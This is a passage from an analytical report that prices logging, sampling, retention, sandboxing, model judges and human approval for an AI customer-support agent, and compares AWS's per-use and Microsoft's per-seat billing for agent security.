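| Tool arguments and results | Which order and account the call named, and whether it succeeded |
| Identities | Which customer, agent and credential were involved |
| Authorisation decisions | Which rule or person allowed the refund |
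| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules | Whether a rerun today would test the same agent |

If the agent uses one account for every database request, the database's log shows only that account, not which customer each request was for. The trace therefore has to link each call to a session and a person. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the appliedAI Institute also recommends recording changes that users make and deciding in advance who may read the logs.

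AWS bases its example on 50 spans of 1 KB per session, with another 2 KB of input and output text for 30% of them. For the shop's million sessions, that comes to:

- Spans: 50 GB × $0.35 = $17.50
- Text: 30 GB × $0.50 = $15.00

The total is $32.50 a month, about 0.5% of the runtime bill. But each support session has 21 spans with text worth keeping (ten model calls, ten tool calls and a search), and the example's total covers only 15. Also, 2 KB holds only about 500 tokens, while even the agent's first model call contains 3,000.

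The shop could log the full input of every model call instead. To leave some margin, take the 12,000-token conversation from AWS's judging example, which is longer than the 7,700 tokens assumed for the support agent. If each of ten steps adds 1,200 tokens, the calls carry

1,200 + 2,400 + … + 12,000 = 66,000 tokens

At four bytes per token, each session comes to 264 KB, which adds up to 264 GB and $132 a month. Adding the spans brings the monthly bill to $149.50, still only about 2% of the runtime cost.

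Most of those 264 GB are repetition. Logging only the new text at each step takes 48 GB and costs $24, and an investigator can rebuild any call by joining the pieces in order, as long as the harness only adds text. If it summarises or drops old messages to save tokens, it has to log those changes too. The advantage of full copies is that the last call's input contains nearly the whole conversation, so that record can substitute for the others.

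### Separate charges for the same data

AWS's $0.35 and $0.50 cover ingestion, or taking data in. AWS charges separately for storing the data, searching it and masking personal details, at the rates of its monitoring service, CloudWatch. Datadog's *Pricing* gives an independent monitoring company's charges for comparison. The table applies these charges to the 314 GB of spans and full inputs, counting each span and its text as one event, for a total of 50 million events a month. The masking rate comes from a March 2026 Datadog price list.

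| Charge | Rate | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | $0.10 per GB | $31 |
| Search index, kept 15 days | $1.70 per million events | $85 |
| Slower storage, kept six months | $0.05 per million events a month | $15 |
| Masking | $0.30 per GB scanned | $94 |
| Export to another monitoring system | $0.25 per GB | $79 |

Ingestion is among the smaller items here. Masking costs three times as much per gigabyte, and the $15 for slower storage leaves out the computing needed to search it. Datadog also sells that storage with search included, at $0.60 per million events, which would bring the $15 to $180. Export to another monitoring system costs money, but copying logs to an archive on AWS, Microsoft or Google storage is included in the ingestion price. (AWS's agent traces use a format that many other monitoring tools can read.)

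### Why some services charge far more

Microsoft Sentinel is a security product that collects logs from across a company and searches them for signs of attack. UnderDefense, a security firm, gives Microsoft's October 2026 list price as $4.30 per GB for the analytics tier, which supports alerts and full searches. The data lake tier, meant for bulk storage, starts at $0.05 per GB.

| Service | AWS's thin traces, 80 GB | Full inputs, 314 GB |
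|---|---|---|
| Sentinel data lake, ingestion only | $4 | $16 |
| AWS, ingestion only | $33 | $150 |
| Datadog logs, searchable for 15 days | $93 | $116 |
| Datadog logs with security analysis | $343 | $366 |
| Sentinel analytics | $344 | $1,350 |
| Datadog agent tracing | About $16,000 | About $16,000 |

Sentinel's analytics tier costs nine to eleven times as much as AWS ingestion, but the price includes security analysis and, according to Redress Compliance, 90 days of retention. Datadog's March list price for security analysis is $5 per million events. With that added, Datadog's price for the thin traces is almost identical to Sentinel's, which suggests that most of Sentinel's premium pays for the analysis.

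The prices diverge for full inputs because Sentinel charges by the gigabyte and Datadog mostly by the event. They cost the same at about 1.6 KB per event, and above that size Datadog is cheaper for a customer who wants security analysis. Charging by the gigabyte also makes accidents expensive. If an agent printed endlessly, as one did at DeepSeek, 50 GB of its output would cost $25 at AWS's text rate but $215 in Sentinel's analytics tier.

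The last row is Datadog's *LLM Observability*, a product built for agents. Datadog charges for each model call, whatever its length, and nothing for tool calls. The Pro plan costs $160 a month and includes 100,000 model calls. The support agent makes ten million, so the bill would be $16,000 if further calls cost the same, though a customer that size would probably negotiate. The price includes evaluation tools and enough masking to cover all 264 GB of inputs. A judge's model calls count towards the bill, so judging each session once would add about $1,600.

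That pricing suits agents that make few, very long calls. At $0.0016 a call, it is cheaper than Sentinel's analytics tier once an input passes about 93,000 tokens. Very few customer-support calls are that long.

A company can also split its traces between tiers. Microsoft recommends the analytics tier for valuable records such as sign-ins, and the data lake for high-volume logs. At 1 KB each, the shop's ten million authorisation decisions would cost about $43 a month in the analytics tier, and everything else would cost about $15 a month in the data lake. The data lake has further charges for processing, storage and queries, according to jeffreyappel.nl. Microsoft's commitment discounts would not help, since the regular tiers start at 100 GB a day and the shop produces about 10 GB.

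A customer may also have no records because the provider includes logs only in more expensive licences, as Microsoft did with some audit logs before 2023.

### What sampling loses

The obvious way to cut a logging bill is to keep a random fraction of events. If the log keeps each event with probability s, independently of the others, an incident made up of k events leaves at least one trace with probability

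1 − (1 − s)^k

and a complete record with probability

s^k

With s = 10% and k = 5, the shop has a 41% chance of keeping at least one of the five events and a 0.001% chance of keeping all five. If a thousand sessions a month go wrong in this way, about 410 of them leave some evidence, but the shop gets a complete record only about once every eight years. For a 95% chance of a complete record, it would have to keep 99% of events, which saves almost nothing compared with keeping them all.

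Keeping 10% of whole sessions costs the same as keeping 10% of events, and gives a 10% chance of a complete record if the incident stays within one session. If an attacker returns five times, the chance of a complete record is again s^k, with k now counting sessions instead of events. Sampling by customer avoids this by keeping all of a chosen customer's sessions, although an attacker with several accounts would defeat it.

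The shop could instead keep the sessions that look suspicious. In the earlier cascade, the small Safeguard classifier flagged 50,850 of a million sessions, including 900 of the 1,000 with a real problem. The table assumes that each step's record holds only its new text and that Datadog's price per call stays constant.

| What the shop keeps | AWS, text only | Datadog agent tracing | Complete record of a five-event incident |
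|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $24 | $16,000 | 100% |
| 10% of events | $2.40 | $1,600 | 0.001% |
| 10% of sessions | $2.40 | $1,600 | 10% |
| Flagged sessions | $1.22 | $814 | 90% |

Logging only flagged sessions seems cheapest before counting the screening, which costs $569 a month. At AWS's prices, screening costs far more than logging everything, so logging only flagged sessions makes sense there only if the company already screens its sessions for other reasons. With Datadog's agent tracing, logging only flagged sessions would save over $14,000.

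The 10% that the classifier misses also aren't random, because they include any attack designed to look harmless, which is the kind an investigator would most want to read. The shop can't know which sessions to keep until they end, so it has to hold the text until then, and it should do so outside the sandbox, where a compromised agent can't edit it. At AWS's rates, sampling would save at most about $20 a month, so I would not sample at all.

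### Short retention and cheap archives

Deleting logs early loses evidence in a different way. Everything is available for a while, and then nothing is. Suppose problems come to light after d days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. The share that surfaces while the log still exists, if the shop keeps it for r days, is

1 − e^(−r/d)

If incidents go unnoticed for 30 days on average, a 15-day log covers 39% of them, a 30-day log 63%, a 90-day log 95% and a 180-day log 99.8%. The 30-day average is an assumption, but it seems reasonable for a fraud that a customer first notices on a bank statement.

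Shorter retention lowers the price, but not proportionally. On Datadog's March price list, indexing a million events costs $2.50 for 30 days of retention and $1.06 for three days. Cutting retention by 90% therefore cuts the price by 58%, or $72 a month for the support agent.

Archiving is a better way to save money. AWS's storage example works out to $0.023 per GB a month, so six months of full traces, about 1,900 GB, would cost $43 a month before compression. But the shop can't search an archive immediately or set alerts on it. Datadog charges $0.10 per compressed gigabyte to scan archived logs, plus its indexing price for whatever matches. Scanning one day of the shop's traces would cost about $1 at most, and scanning all six months less than $190. Archiving a log that someone might read twice a year is much cheaper than keeping it all searchable.

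### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for the records some companies must keep. The requirement covers high-risk AI systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) and those in certain regulated products (Annex I).

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists detailed log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include, among other things, the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act requires traceability that suits the system's purpose but doesn't specify whether the log must contain prompts or tool results.

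The provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must meet that requirement. Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, it must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

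A support agent that handles parcels and refunds probably isn't high-risk. A company that built a similar agent to screen job applicants and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. Traces in its own AWS account would presumably count as under its control, but records held by the model's developer would not. If the company used Datadog's agent tracing, which keeps traces for 15 days, or up to 90 with a paid extension, it would have to copy them elsewhere to keep them for six months.

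None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not change the wording of the three articles, but it lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for products covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. I am unsure how this exemption will work for agents, since a company may replace an agent's model several times a year and could argue that the design has stayed the same.

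The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data needed for an investigation. A company that deletes logs automatically therefore needs a way to stop the deletion.

### Logs as a liability

A full log is also a target for attackers because it holds customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps card numbers that someone typed into the chat. Much of this is already in the shop's ticket system, but the log adds another copy, along with database results that the customer never saw. Logging the full input of every call stores an early message up to ten times, and each export creates another copy to protect.

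This risk can easily cost more than the storage. Suppose the log has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a breach costs the shop $1 per exposed conversation. Both numbers are guesses. Six months of logs hold six million conversations, so the expected loss is $5,000 a month, over a hundred times the $43 archive bill. With 15 days of logs, it is about $420 a month.

Masking reduces the harm, but it can destroy evidence. If the software blacks out every account number, an investigator can't tell that forty refunds went to the same account. Replacing each number with a consistent code preserves the pattern, and the shop can keep the key to the codes somewhere safer. Scanners can still miss sensitive details, such as a customer's description of an illness, that don't look like a card number. The shop should therefore also limit who can read the logs and record who does. Datadog charges 2% of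 a customer's spending for its Audit Trail, which tracks activity within Datadog.

Privacy is a much stronger reason to delete conversation text than to delete the rest of the trace. Tool names, amounts, rule decisions and versions reveal fairly little about a customer, and they are enough to show which refund went wrong and what allowed it. The shop could keep those for six months and delete the text after 30 days, except in sessions that someone has flagged or disputed. On the same guesses, the expected breach loss from the text would fall to about $830 a month. But for the 37% of incidents that surface after 30 days, the shop would have no conversation to read unless someone had already flagged the session. A company bound by the six-month rule may not have this option if the text is part of the logs its system generates automatically.

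## One deployment priced at three levels of protection

The shop pays monthly for sandboxes, checks, approvals and logs, and it can buy more or less of each. This section compares three versions of the support agent, each handling the same million sessions.

At the minimal level, nine sessions share each rented machine and the shop keeps only AWS's limited traces. At the middle level, every session has its own microVM, an authorisation check runs on every tool call, and a model judge reviews one session in ten. At the strict level, the judge reviews every session, the shop logs the full input of every model call, and one action in a thousand needs a person's approval before it goes through.

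### The monthly bill

All the rates below come from AWS, except the $1.54 per approval, which comes from US wage data.

- Shared machines: 1,000,000 × $0.05395 ÷ 9 = $5,994
- MicroVMs: 1,000,000 × $0.006703 = $6,703
- Gateway: 10,000,000 × $0.000005 = $50
- Authorisation: 10,000,000 × $0.000025 = $250
- Judge: 1,000,000 × ($0.0005 + $0.0024 + $0.00015) = $3,050
- Basic logs: 50 GB × $0.35 + 30 GB × $0.50 = $32.50
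- Full logs: 264 GB × $0.50 = $132, plus $17.50 for spans
- Approvals: 10,000 × $1.54 = $15,400

| Line | Minimal | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines or microVMs | $5,994 | $6,703 | $6,703 |
| Gateway | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Authorisation checks | – | $250 | $250 |
| Model judge | – | $305 | $3,050 |
| Logs | $32.50 | $32.50 | $149.50 |
| Human approval | – | – | $15,400 |
| Total | $6,077 | $7,341 | $25,603 |

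The cost estimates for the judge and the full log are probably too high, because they use AWS's 12,000-token conversation and the support agent's transcript is closer to 7,700 tokens.

Moving from the minimal to the middle level costs $1,264 more a month, and $709 of that is for isolation. The $709 overstates the cost of isolation because it assumes nine sessions per shared machine, which would leave the machine short of memory about 20% of the time. With seven sessions per machine, the minimal level would cost $7,790, or $449 more than the middle level.

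### What one approval in a thousand costs

The median customer service representative in the US earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Employers also pay for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 69.9% of what private employers spend on labour, so an hour of a representative's time costs roughly

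$21.53 ÷ 0.699 = $30.80

A three-minute approval therefore costs $1.54. The 69.9% is an average over all private industry, and the true figure for call-centre staff may differ.

| Share of actions approved | Approvals a month | Cost | Compared with the rest of the strict bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $1,540 | 0.15 times |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $15,400 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 100,000 | $154,000 | 15 times |
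| 10% | 1,000,000 | $1,540,000 | 151 times |

Human approval costs more than everything else on the strict bill combined once there are about 6,600 approvals a month, or one action in 1,500. The result doesn't depend much on the wage. A tenth of representatives earn less than $15.27 an hour, and at that wage 10,000 approvals would still cost about $10,900, compared with $10,200 for all the other lines together. The time per approval matters more. If the reviewer needed only one minute, the same approvals would cost about $5,100, though a one-minute review may not be very thorough.

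### Adding the model

The model bill is based on 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per session, slightly less input and more output than in the earlier sums. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists $0.10 and $0.50 for a small, fast model when each prompt is under 100,000 tokens. The support agent's prompts are well under that limit.

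- Fable 5.2: 50,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 + 3,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.52 a session, or $520,000 a month
- Haiku 5.5: 50,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 + 3,000 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0065 a session, or $6,500 a month

Buying from OpenAI would change nothing here. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable, and in September OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at its equivalent of the Haiku price, $0.10 and $0.50.

In the next table, the cost of protection is whatever the shop pays above the minimal level.

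| Level | Cost of protection | Total with Fable | Protection's share | Total with Haiku | Protection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | $1,264 | $527,300 | 0.2% | $13,800 | 9% |
| Strict, no human approval | $4,126 | $530,200 | 0.8% | $16,700 | 25% |
| Strict | $19,526 | $545,600 | 3.6% | $32,100 | 61% |

For each dollar of Fable tokens, strict protection costs about four cents. For each dollar of Haiku tokens it costs three dollars.

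The Haiku column is more realistic for a shop that handles parcels and refunds, because Anthropic recommends Haiku for live support and Fable for the hardest technical work. So protection looks most expensive relative to the model in ordinary deployments like this one.

The strict level is still affordable, even at a large share of the bill. Choosing Haiku over Fable saves $513,500 a month, enough to pay for strict protection 26 times over. A company that switches to a cheaper model could spend a small part of the saving on checking it, and probably should if the cheaper model makes more mistakes. But a manager who sees only the new bill will see protection as the largest item without seeing the saving.

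### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows protection's share of the total when one assumption changes and the others stay put.

| Change | Middle, Fable | Middle, Haiku | Strict, Fable | Strict, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9% | 3.6% | 61% |
| Sessions twice as long, with twice the steps | 0.2% | 8% | 2.6% | 56% |
| 70% waiting instead of 90% | 1.0% | 30% | 4.3% | 65% |
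| 13 judges instead of one | 0.9% | 28% | 9.6% | 82% |
| Cheaper tokens through caching | 0.6% | 12% | 8.6% | 69% |

**Session length.** Longer sessions make protection slightly cheaper in relative terms. If the opening call has 2,750 tokens and each step adds 500, a ten-step session uses 50,000 input tokens and a twenty-step session uses 150,000. The model's input bill triples, while authorisation and approval costs only double. The cost of full logs roughly quadruples because they repeat the whole conversation at every step, but it starts so low that the increase is less than $400 a month.

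If the session takes twenty minutes because the customer types slowly, but the ten steps and the processor time stay the same, isolation is cheaper than sharing. The microVMs cost about $11,280 a month, compared with $11,990 for the shared machines, because active billing doesn't charge for the extra idle processor time.

The same billing rule makes microVMs more expensive when the agent spends less time waiting. At 70% waiting, the microVM bill rises to $10,957 while the shared machines still cost $5,994, so the price of isolation rises from $709 to $4,963. At 30% waiting, the bottom of AWS's typical range, the microVMs would cost $19,464, and the shop would pay less with a provider that bills by wall-clock time, at about $15,150.

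These figures assume the processor is fully busy whenever the agent isn't waiting. At an average use of 13.2% of one core, the higher of the two averages in *AgentCgroup*, isolation would cost about $1,390 a month, which is still small.

Each additional judge on every session costs another $3,050, so five of them cost about as much as the human approvals. The choice of model affects the cost more than the number of judges does. AWS lets customers bring their own judge for $0.50 per thousand jobs plus the cost of the model's tokens. Anthropic halves token prices for work submitted in batches, which suits a judge that reads finished sessions. A batch judge would cost about $1,140 a month on Haiku and $51,500 on Fable.

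This weakens the most reassuring figure in the tables, the 3.6% share with Fable, which depends on a cheap judge being able to assess a frontier model's work. If the judge has to be as capable as the agent, strict protection accounts for 11% of the Fable total even with the batch discount.

Caching is the easiest way for the shop to cut its own model bill. On Fable, storing new text costs $10 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20. The agent stores 7,250 tokens and rereads 42,750 over ten steps, so caching cuts the monthly bill from $520,000 to about $201,000. On Haiku, the bill falls from $6,500 to about $2,800. Protection still costs the same, so its share of total spending rises.

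List prices have moved further than that. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The reference workload would have cost about $68,000 a month on that model before the cut and $13,600 after it. By September, it would have cost $6,500 on GPT-6 Luna. Over those few months, the middle level's protection would have risen from 2% to 9% of the total with no change in its own price.

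Prices for the top models have started to fall too, with Fable 5.2 costing a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Labour costs have not fallen. Private employers' average cost per hour worked rose from $46.60 in March 2026 to $46.89 in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026).

### Which results depend on AWS

The high cost of human approval does not depend on AWS's example. With one action in a thousand sent for approval, it is the largest protection cost at the strict level in every row of the table except the one with 13 judges. Authorisation checks also stay cheap, at less than 3% of the middle level's total in every row.

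In every row, protection also takes a much larger share of the cost with a cheap model, and Li and colleagues' tests support this for sandboxes. With Haiku, the microVM accounts for 51% of the combined cost of tokens and sandbox, compared with 74.2% in their tests with GPT-6 Luna, which has the same price. The exact share varies between jobs, and even between models with the same price. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both list at $2 and $10, but the sandbox's share was about twice as large with GPT-6.1 Sol. Cheaper cached tokens on the newer model may explain part of the gap, and a different number of tokens per task could explain the rest. The 50,000 tokens assumed here could be wrong by a similar margin.

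The low price of isolation is much more fragile, because it depends on the agent waiting most of the time and the provider not charging for the waiting. Anthropic hosts agents for $0.08 per hour of running time, which excludes time spent waiting for the customer's next message or for someone to approve a tool call. A million ten-minute sessions would cost about the same as AWS's $6,703 if each ran for about five minutes, and $13,300 if each ran for all ten. OpenAI's hosted containers, which run code for its models, cost $0.12 per 20 minutes with 4 GB of memory, the smallest size that fits the agent's 2.5 GB peak. Billed by the minute, the same million sessions would cost $60,000.

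Logs are cheap only at AWS's ingestion rate. Datadog's agent tracing would add about $16,000 a month, slightly more than the human approvals cost. The judge cost estimate is also uncertain. Running one judge on every session would cost $23,450 at the higher token rates in AWS's health-coaching example.

### What the bill leaves out

Someone has to write the authorisation rules, tune the judge and read its results. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for an engineer, two working days cost about $1,400, more than a month of the middle level's protection. For a company using a cheap model, engineering time may well be the main cost of moving up a level.

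Negotiated discounts could matter more than any line in the table. Anthropic says high-volume customers may get them, and 10% off the Fable bill would save $52,000 a month, twice the strict level's bill before tokens. At AWS's committed rate for microVMs, the middle level costs $5,875, less than the minimal level at full price, although a customer that commits to rented machines can get a discount on those too.

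The token price already includes some protection, such as the safeguards Anthropic runs on its own models. By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so a shop that deletes its own logs sooner hasn't deleted every copy. Other protection costs extra. Anthropic charges 10% more to process requests only in the US, which adds $52,000 a month with Fable and $650 with Haiku.

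The bill also excludes the cost of false alarms and of customers who give up during a delay, as well as the savings from preventing losses such as a stolen account or a refund sent to the wrong person. The strict level costs $18,262 a month more than the middle one, about the value of 122 wrong refunds of $150, so whether it pays for itself depends on how many such errors it would stop.

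## Security sold per use, per seat and in suites

AWS charges for most of its protections by use, so the shop's bill rises with the number of sessions. Microsoft sells similar protections at a fixed monthly price per employee, and charges some customers less if they buy a larger suite. Two companies can therefore pay very different amounts to protect similar agents.

### A meter on every check

AWS charges no minimum fee for its authorisation checks or model judges, so a developer who tests an agent with a hundred tool calls pays a quarter of a cent for the authorisation checks. Google Cloud also charges by usage for its text classifier, Model Armor, and the free monthly allowance would cover about 400 of the shop's sessions.

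AWS makes an exception for its identity service, which supplies the tokens and keys an agent needs to access outside systems. AWS charges $0.01 per thousand requests but waives the fee if the agent uses AgentCore's runtime or gateway. If the support agent requested a key for each of its ten million monthly tool calls, the waiver would save the shop $100 a month. That is little compared with the runtime bill, but a company selling a separate identity service to AWS's customers has to compete with a free one.

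### A seat for every responsible person

Microsoft launched Agent 365, its product for managing and securing agents, on 1 May 2026. It costs $15 per user per month, or comes with Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 suite of office software, AI and security. Each licence covers one person and all the agents they use, own or manage. Microsoft sets no cap on the number of agents per licensed user in its July licensing FAQ, though "fair usage" limits may apply.

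Some features come with any Microsoft cloud subscription, and others need the paid licence.

| Feature | Any cloud subscription | Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and registry (an inventory of agents) | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking or deleting an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Finding AI tools on employees' devices | Yes | Yes |
| Audit logs | Listed | Listed |
| Limits on which tools an agent may use | No | Yes |
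| Data-loss prevention (stopping sensitive data from leaving) | No | Yes |
| Threat detection and blocking | No | Yes |
| Posture management (finding risky settings) | No | Yes |

An administrator without the licence can block a misbehaving agent but has to learn about the misbehaviour some other way.

Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the launch. The registry is free, so that number doesn't measure how many agents have paid protection. An inventory is also cheap to provide. At AWS's price for its own registry, $0.40 per thousand records, listing all 50 million would cost about $20,000 a month, before any search charges.

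When Microsoft's security tools find an unapproved agent, an administrator still has to register it and give it an identity before the full controls apply, according to Microsoft's *ME7 A365 Launch FAQ for Partners* (2026).

A company that lacks Microsoft's other security products has to pay more than the $15. In April, Microsoft (2026) said that Agent 365 had no licensing prerequisite. Licensing School's *Entra Tenant Governance* records that from 1 June most large customers needed Microsoft 365 E5, the suite below E7. Two weeks later, Microsoft began to accept its Defender and Purview security suites as an alternative, if the customer had both. The August FAQ from Microsoft (2026) specifies that the alternative to E5 is both security suites plus E3, a cheaper office suite.

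Microsoft's reason is that Agent 365 relies on these products. For example, Defender can't hunt for threats involving cloud agents without the higher licence. E5 costs $60, so a company with no existing licences would pay $75 per user.

In the FAQ's example, a company has 8,500 employees: 5,000 have E3 and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot; 1,000 have E5; and 2,500 are frontline workers with the required security suite. The company can buy Agent 365 only for the last two groups, or 3,500 people. The other 5,000 are ineligible until the company upgrades their licenses, although they already use Copilot and may well be the most likely to use agents.

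Small deployments may not need the Agent 365 licence. Sanfilippo's *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance* (2026) points out that Microsoft still offers the agent governance tools it had before Agent 365, although they are scattered across several products and some need their own licences. However, according to SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026), security features for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry were due to move from two existing Defender products to the Agent 365 licence on 1 July.

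### What each rule rewards

For the price of one Agent 365 seat, a company could buy 600,000 authorisation checks from AWS or about 4,900 judged sessions. The products differ, so this comparison doesn't show which is better value. As a deployment grows, per-seat charges rise with the number of seats, while per-use charges rise with the number of checks or sessions.

If every session needs ten authorisation checks and one judge, together they cost $0.0033 per session at AWS. The table compares that cost with the price of Agent 365 seats, excluding the cost of E5.

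| Deployment | AWS, per month | Agent 365, per month |
|---|---|---|
| One support agent with a million sessions and three responsible staff | $3,300 | $45 |
| 1,000 employees, each with 100 agent sessions | $330 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 employees, each with 10,000 agent sessions | $33,000 | $15,000 |

The two cost the same at about 4,500 sessions per licensed person. The first row assumes that Microsoft doesn't require licences for the shop's customers.

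When security is billed per use, each extra check adds to the bill, so buyers have a reason to check less. The effect is weak for fixed rules, which cost the shop very little, and stronger for judges. To save money, a manager might have one session in ten judged instead of every session. The buyer also pays for traffic that others cause, so an attacker who opened a million extra sessions would add $3,300 to the shop's security costs.

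Under per-seat pricing, an additional agent adds nothing to the bill, so a company has no financial reason to leave it unprotected. Protecting it still takes some work, however. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, auditing starts automatically for each new agent, but an administrator has to add the agent to the data-loss policies, by name or through a group. If one of these policies blocks an agent's message, the agent isn't notified, and its owner has to watch for the consequences.

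With per-seat pricing, the buyer saves money by licensing fewer people. Microsoft requires a licence for anyone who lets an agent act with their access, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent that has its own access. It only recommends one for other employees who use agents. A company could therefore name one employee as the sponsor of a thousand agents with their own access and pay $15 a month. Spending three minutes a month on each agent would take that person 50 hours a month.

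Companies find it harder to save money on delegated agents because each user needs a seat. A company with 1,000 users that licensed only 200 of them would save $12,000 a month. The other 800 people's agents would not be licensed for the paid protections, even if those agents could open the same shared files. Microsoft treats this as a breach of its licensing terms but concedes that customers can see only partly which users interact with which agents. A company could therefore leave some agents uncovered by mistake.

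Per-seat pricing also changes the seller's incentives. AWS earns more when a customer runs more checks, while Microsoft earns the same $15 per seat however much analysis it performs. Because that analysis costs Microsoft money, it has a reason to limit heavy use or charge for it later. The FAQ says there are no usage charges for Agent 365 "yet".

Microsoft already combines per-seat pricing with usage limits in its E5 suite. According to SAMexpert, E5 includes 400 units a month of Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security analysts, for every 1,000 users. Microsoft plans to charge $6 for each additional unit, though it had not started by June. A company with 1,000 users that needed 500 units in a month would then pay $600 extra. Miller (2026) warns in *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* that Microsoft often wins a sale with a per-user price and adds usage charges later, and thinks it may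 do the same with E7.

Running the agents costs extra in any case. Windows 365 for Agents, a virtual computer for agents that need a desktop or browser, costs $0.40 an hour.

### Why a suite can beat a better product

E7 costs less than its parts. The prices below are SAMexpert's, per user per month.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 |
| Entra Suite (identity and network access) | $12 |
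| Agent 365 | $15 |
| Total if bought separately | $117 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 |

A customer that already has E5 and Copilot pays $90. Adding Agent 365 alone would raise that to $105, but E7, which includes all three products and the Entra Suite, costs $99. A rival security product therefore has to compete with an extra $9 instead of $15.

In an invented example, a bank and a law firm both have E5 and Copilot. The bank runs many agents and the law firm runs few. A rival sells a better product than Agent 365 at cost, for $16. Neither buyer has any use for the Entra Suite. A buyer's gain is what a product is worth to them minus its price.

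| Per user per month | Bank | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Agent 365 | $20 | $10 |
| Value of the rival's product | $26 | $13 |
| Gain from Agent 365 at $15 | $5 | −$5 |
| Gain from the rival at $16 | $10 | −$3 |
| Gain from E7 at $9 extra | $11 | $1 |

Without the suite, the bank buys the rival's product and the law firm goes without protection. Both choose E7 when it is available. The law firm is then protected and the bank's total bill falls from $106 to $99, but the bank has the weaker product and the rival loses its only customer.

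More generally, if the rival's product is worth q more than Agent 365 and costs p, it beats the suite only when

q > p − 9

The rival would need only q > p − 15 to beat Agent 365 sold alone. The suite therefore raises the required advantage by $6, and by more for a buyer who also values the Entra Suite. The rival could win back the bank by charging less than $15, or the law firm by charging less than $12, but it would lose money on either sale. If the rival closes, the bank can't return to the better product, and Microsoft has less reason to keep its own price low.

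Discounts can raise the barrier further. SAMexpert lists a 10% promotion on E7 for customers with at least ten seats, which runs until the end of December 2026 and lowers the price to $89.10. E5 and Copilot together cost more than that at list price, so such a customer would pay more without Agent 365 than with it, unless Microsoft also discounted E5 and Copilot.

Besides its low price, a suite offers integration. If one company's software handles both an agent's identity and threat detection, an alert can lead directly to a restriction on that agent's access. With separate products, someone has to build and maintain that connection. Microsoft encourages its sales partners to make this argument, contrasting Agent 365 with "a bolt-on from another vendor". But the integration is far from complete. *Agent 365* (Sanfilippo, 2026) reports that connecting agents often takes work by developers and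 IT staff, and that some agent activity still can't be monitored or controlled.

The discount also matters less to customers without Copilot, who make up over 95% of Microsoft 365's installed base, according to SAMexpert. A customer with only E5 would pay a total of $75 after adding Agent 365, or $99 for E7, so a rival still competes with Agent 365's $15 price. Miller recommends that most organisations start by deploying E7 to a small group of heavy AI users, and has seen little demand for the Entra Suite. But he expects Microsoft to eventually press customers to buy E7 for everyone, as it did with E5.

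The E5 requirement also affects companies that compete with Microsoft in identity, threat detection and data protection. A customer that buys E5 to get Agent 365 already has Microsoft's products in all three areas, so it would pay twice if it used a rival's product in any of them.

### When the useful log cost extra

Suites and licence levels also determine who can detect an attack. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China began reading email hosted by Microsoft. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. It accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

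The US State Department noticed the intrusion in June through an alert its security staff had set up using MailItemsAccessed, a log event that records access to messages in a mailbox. The department had this event because it paid for Microsoft's top government licence, while customers on cheaper plans did not receive it. The department told Microsoft, which investigated and identified other victims.

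In an April 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, which had not detected the theft of its own key, and recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge.

Microsoft had changed its policy by then. In July 2023 it announced that customers with standard auditing would receive the detailed email records and more than 30 other types of log data that it had kept for premium customers. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. US federal agencies on the cheaper plans started to get the new logs in February 2024.

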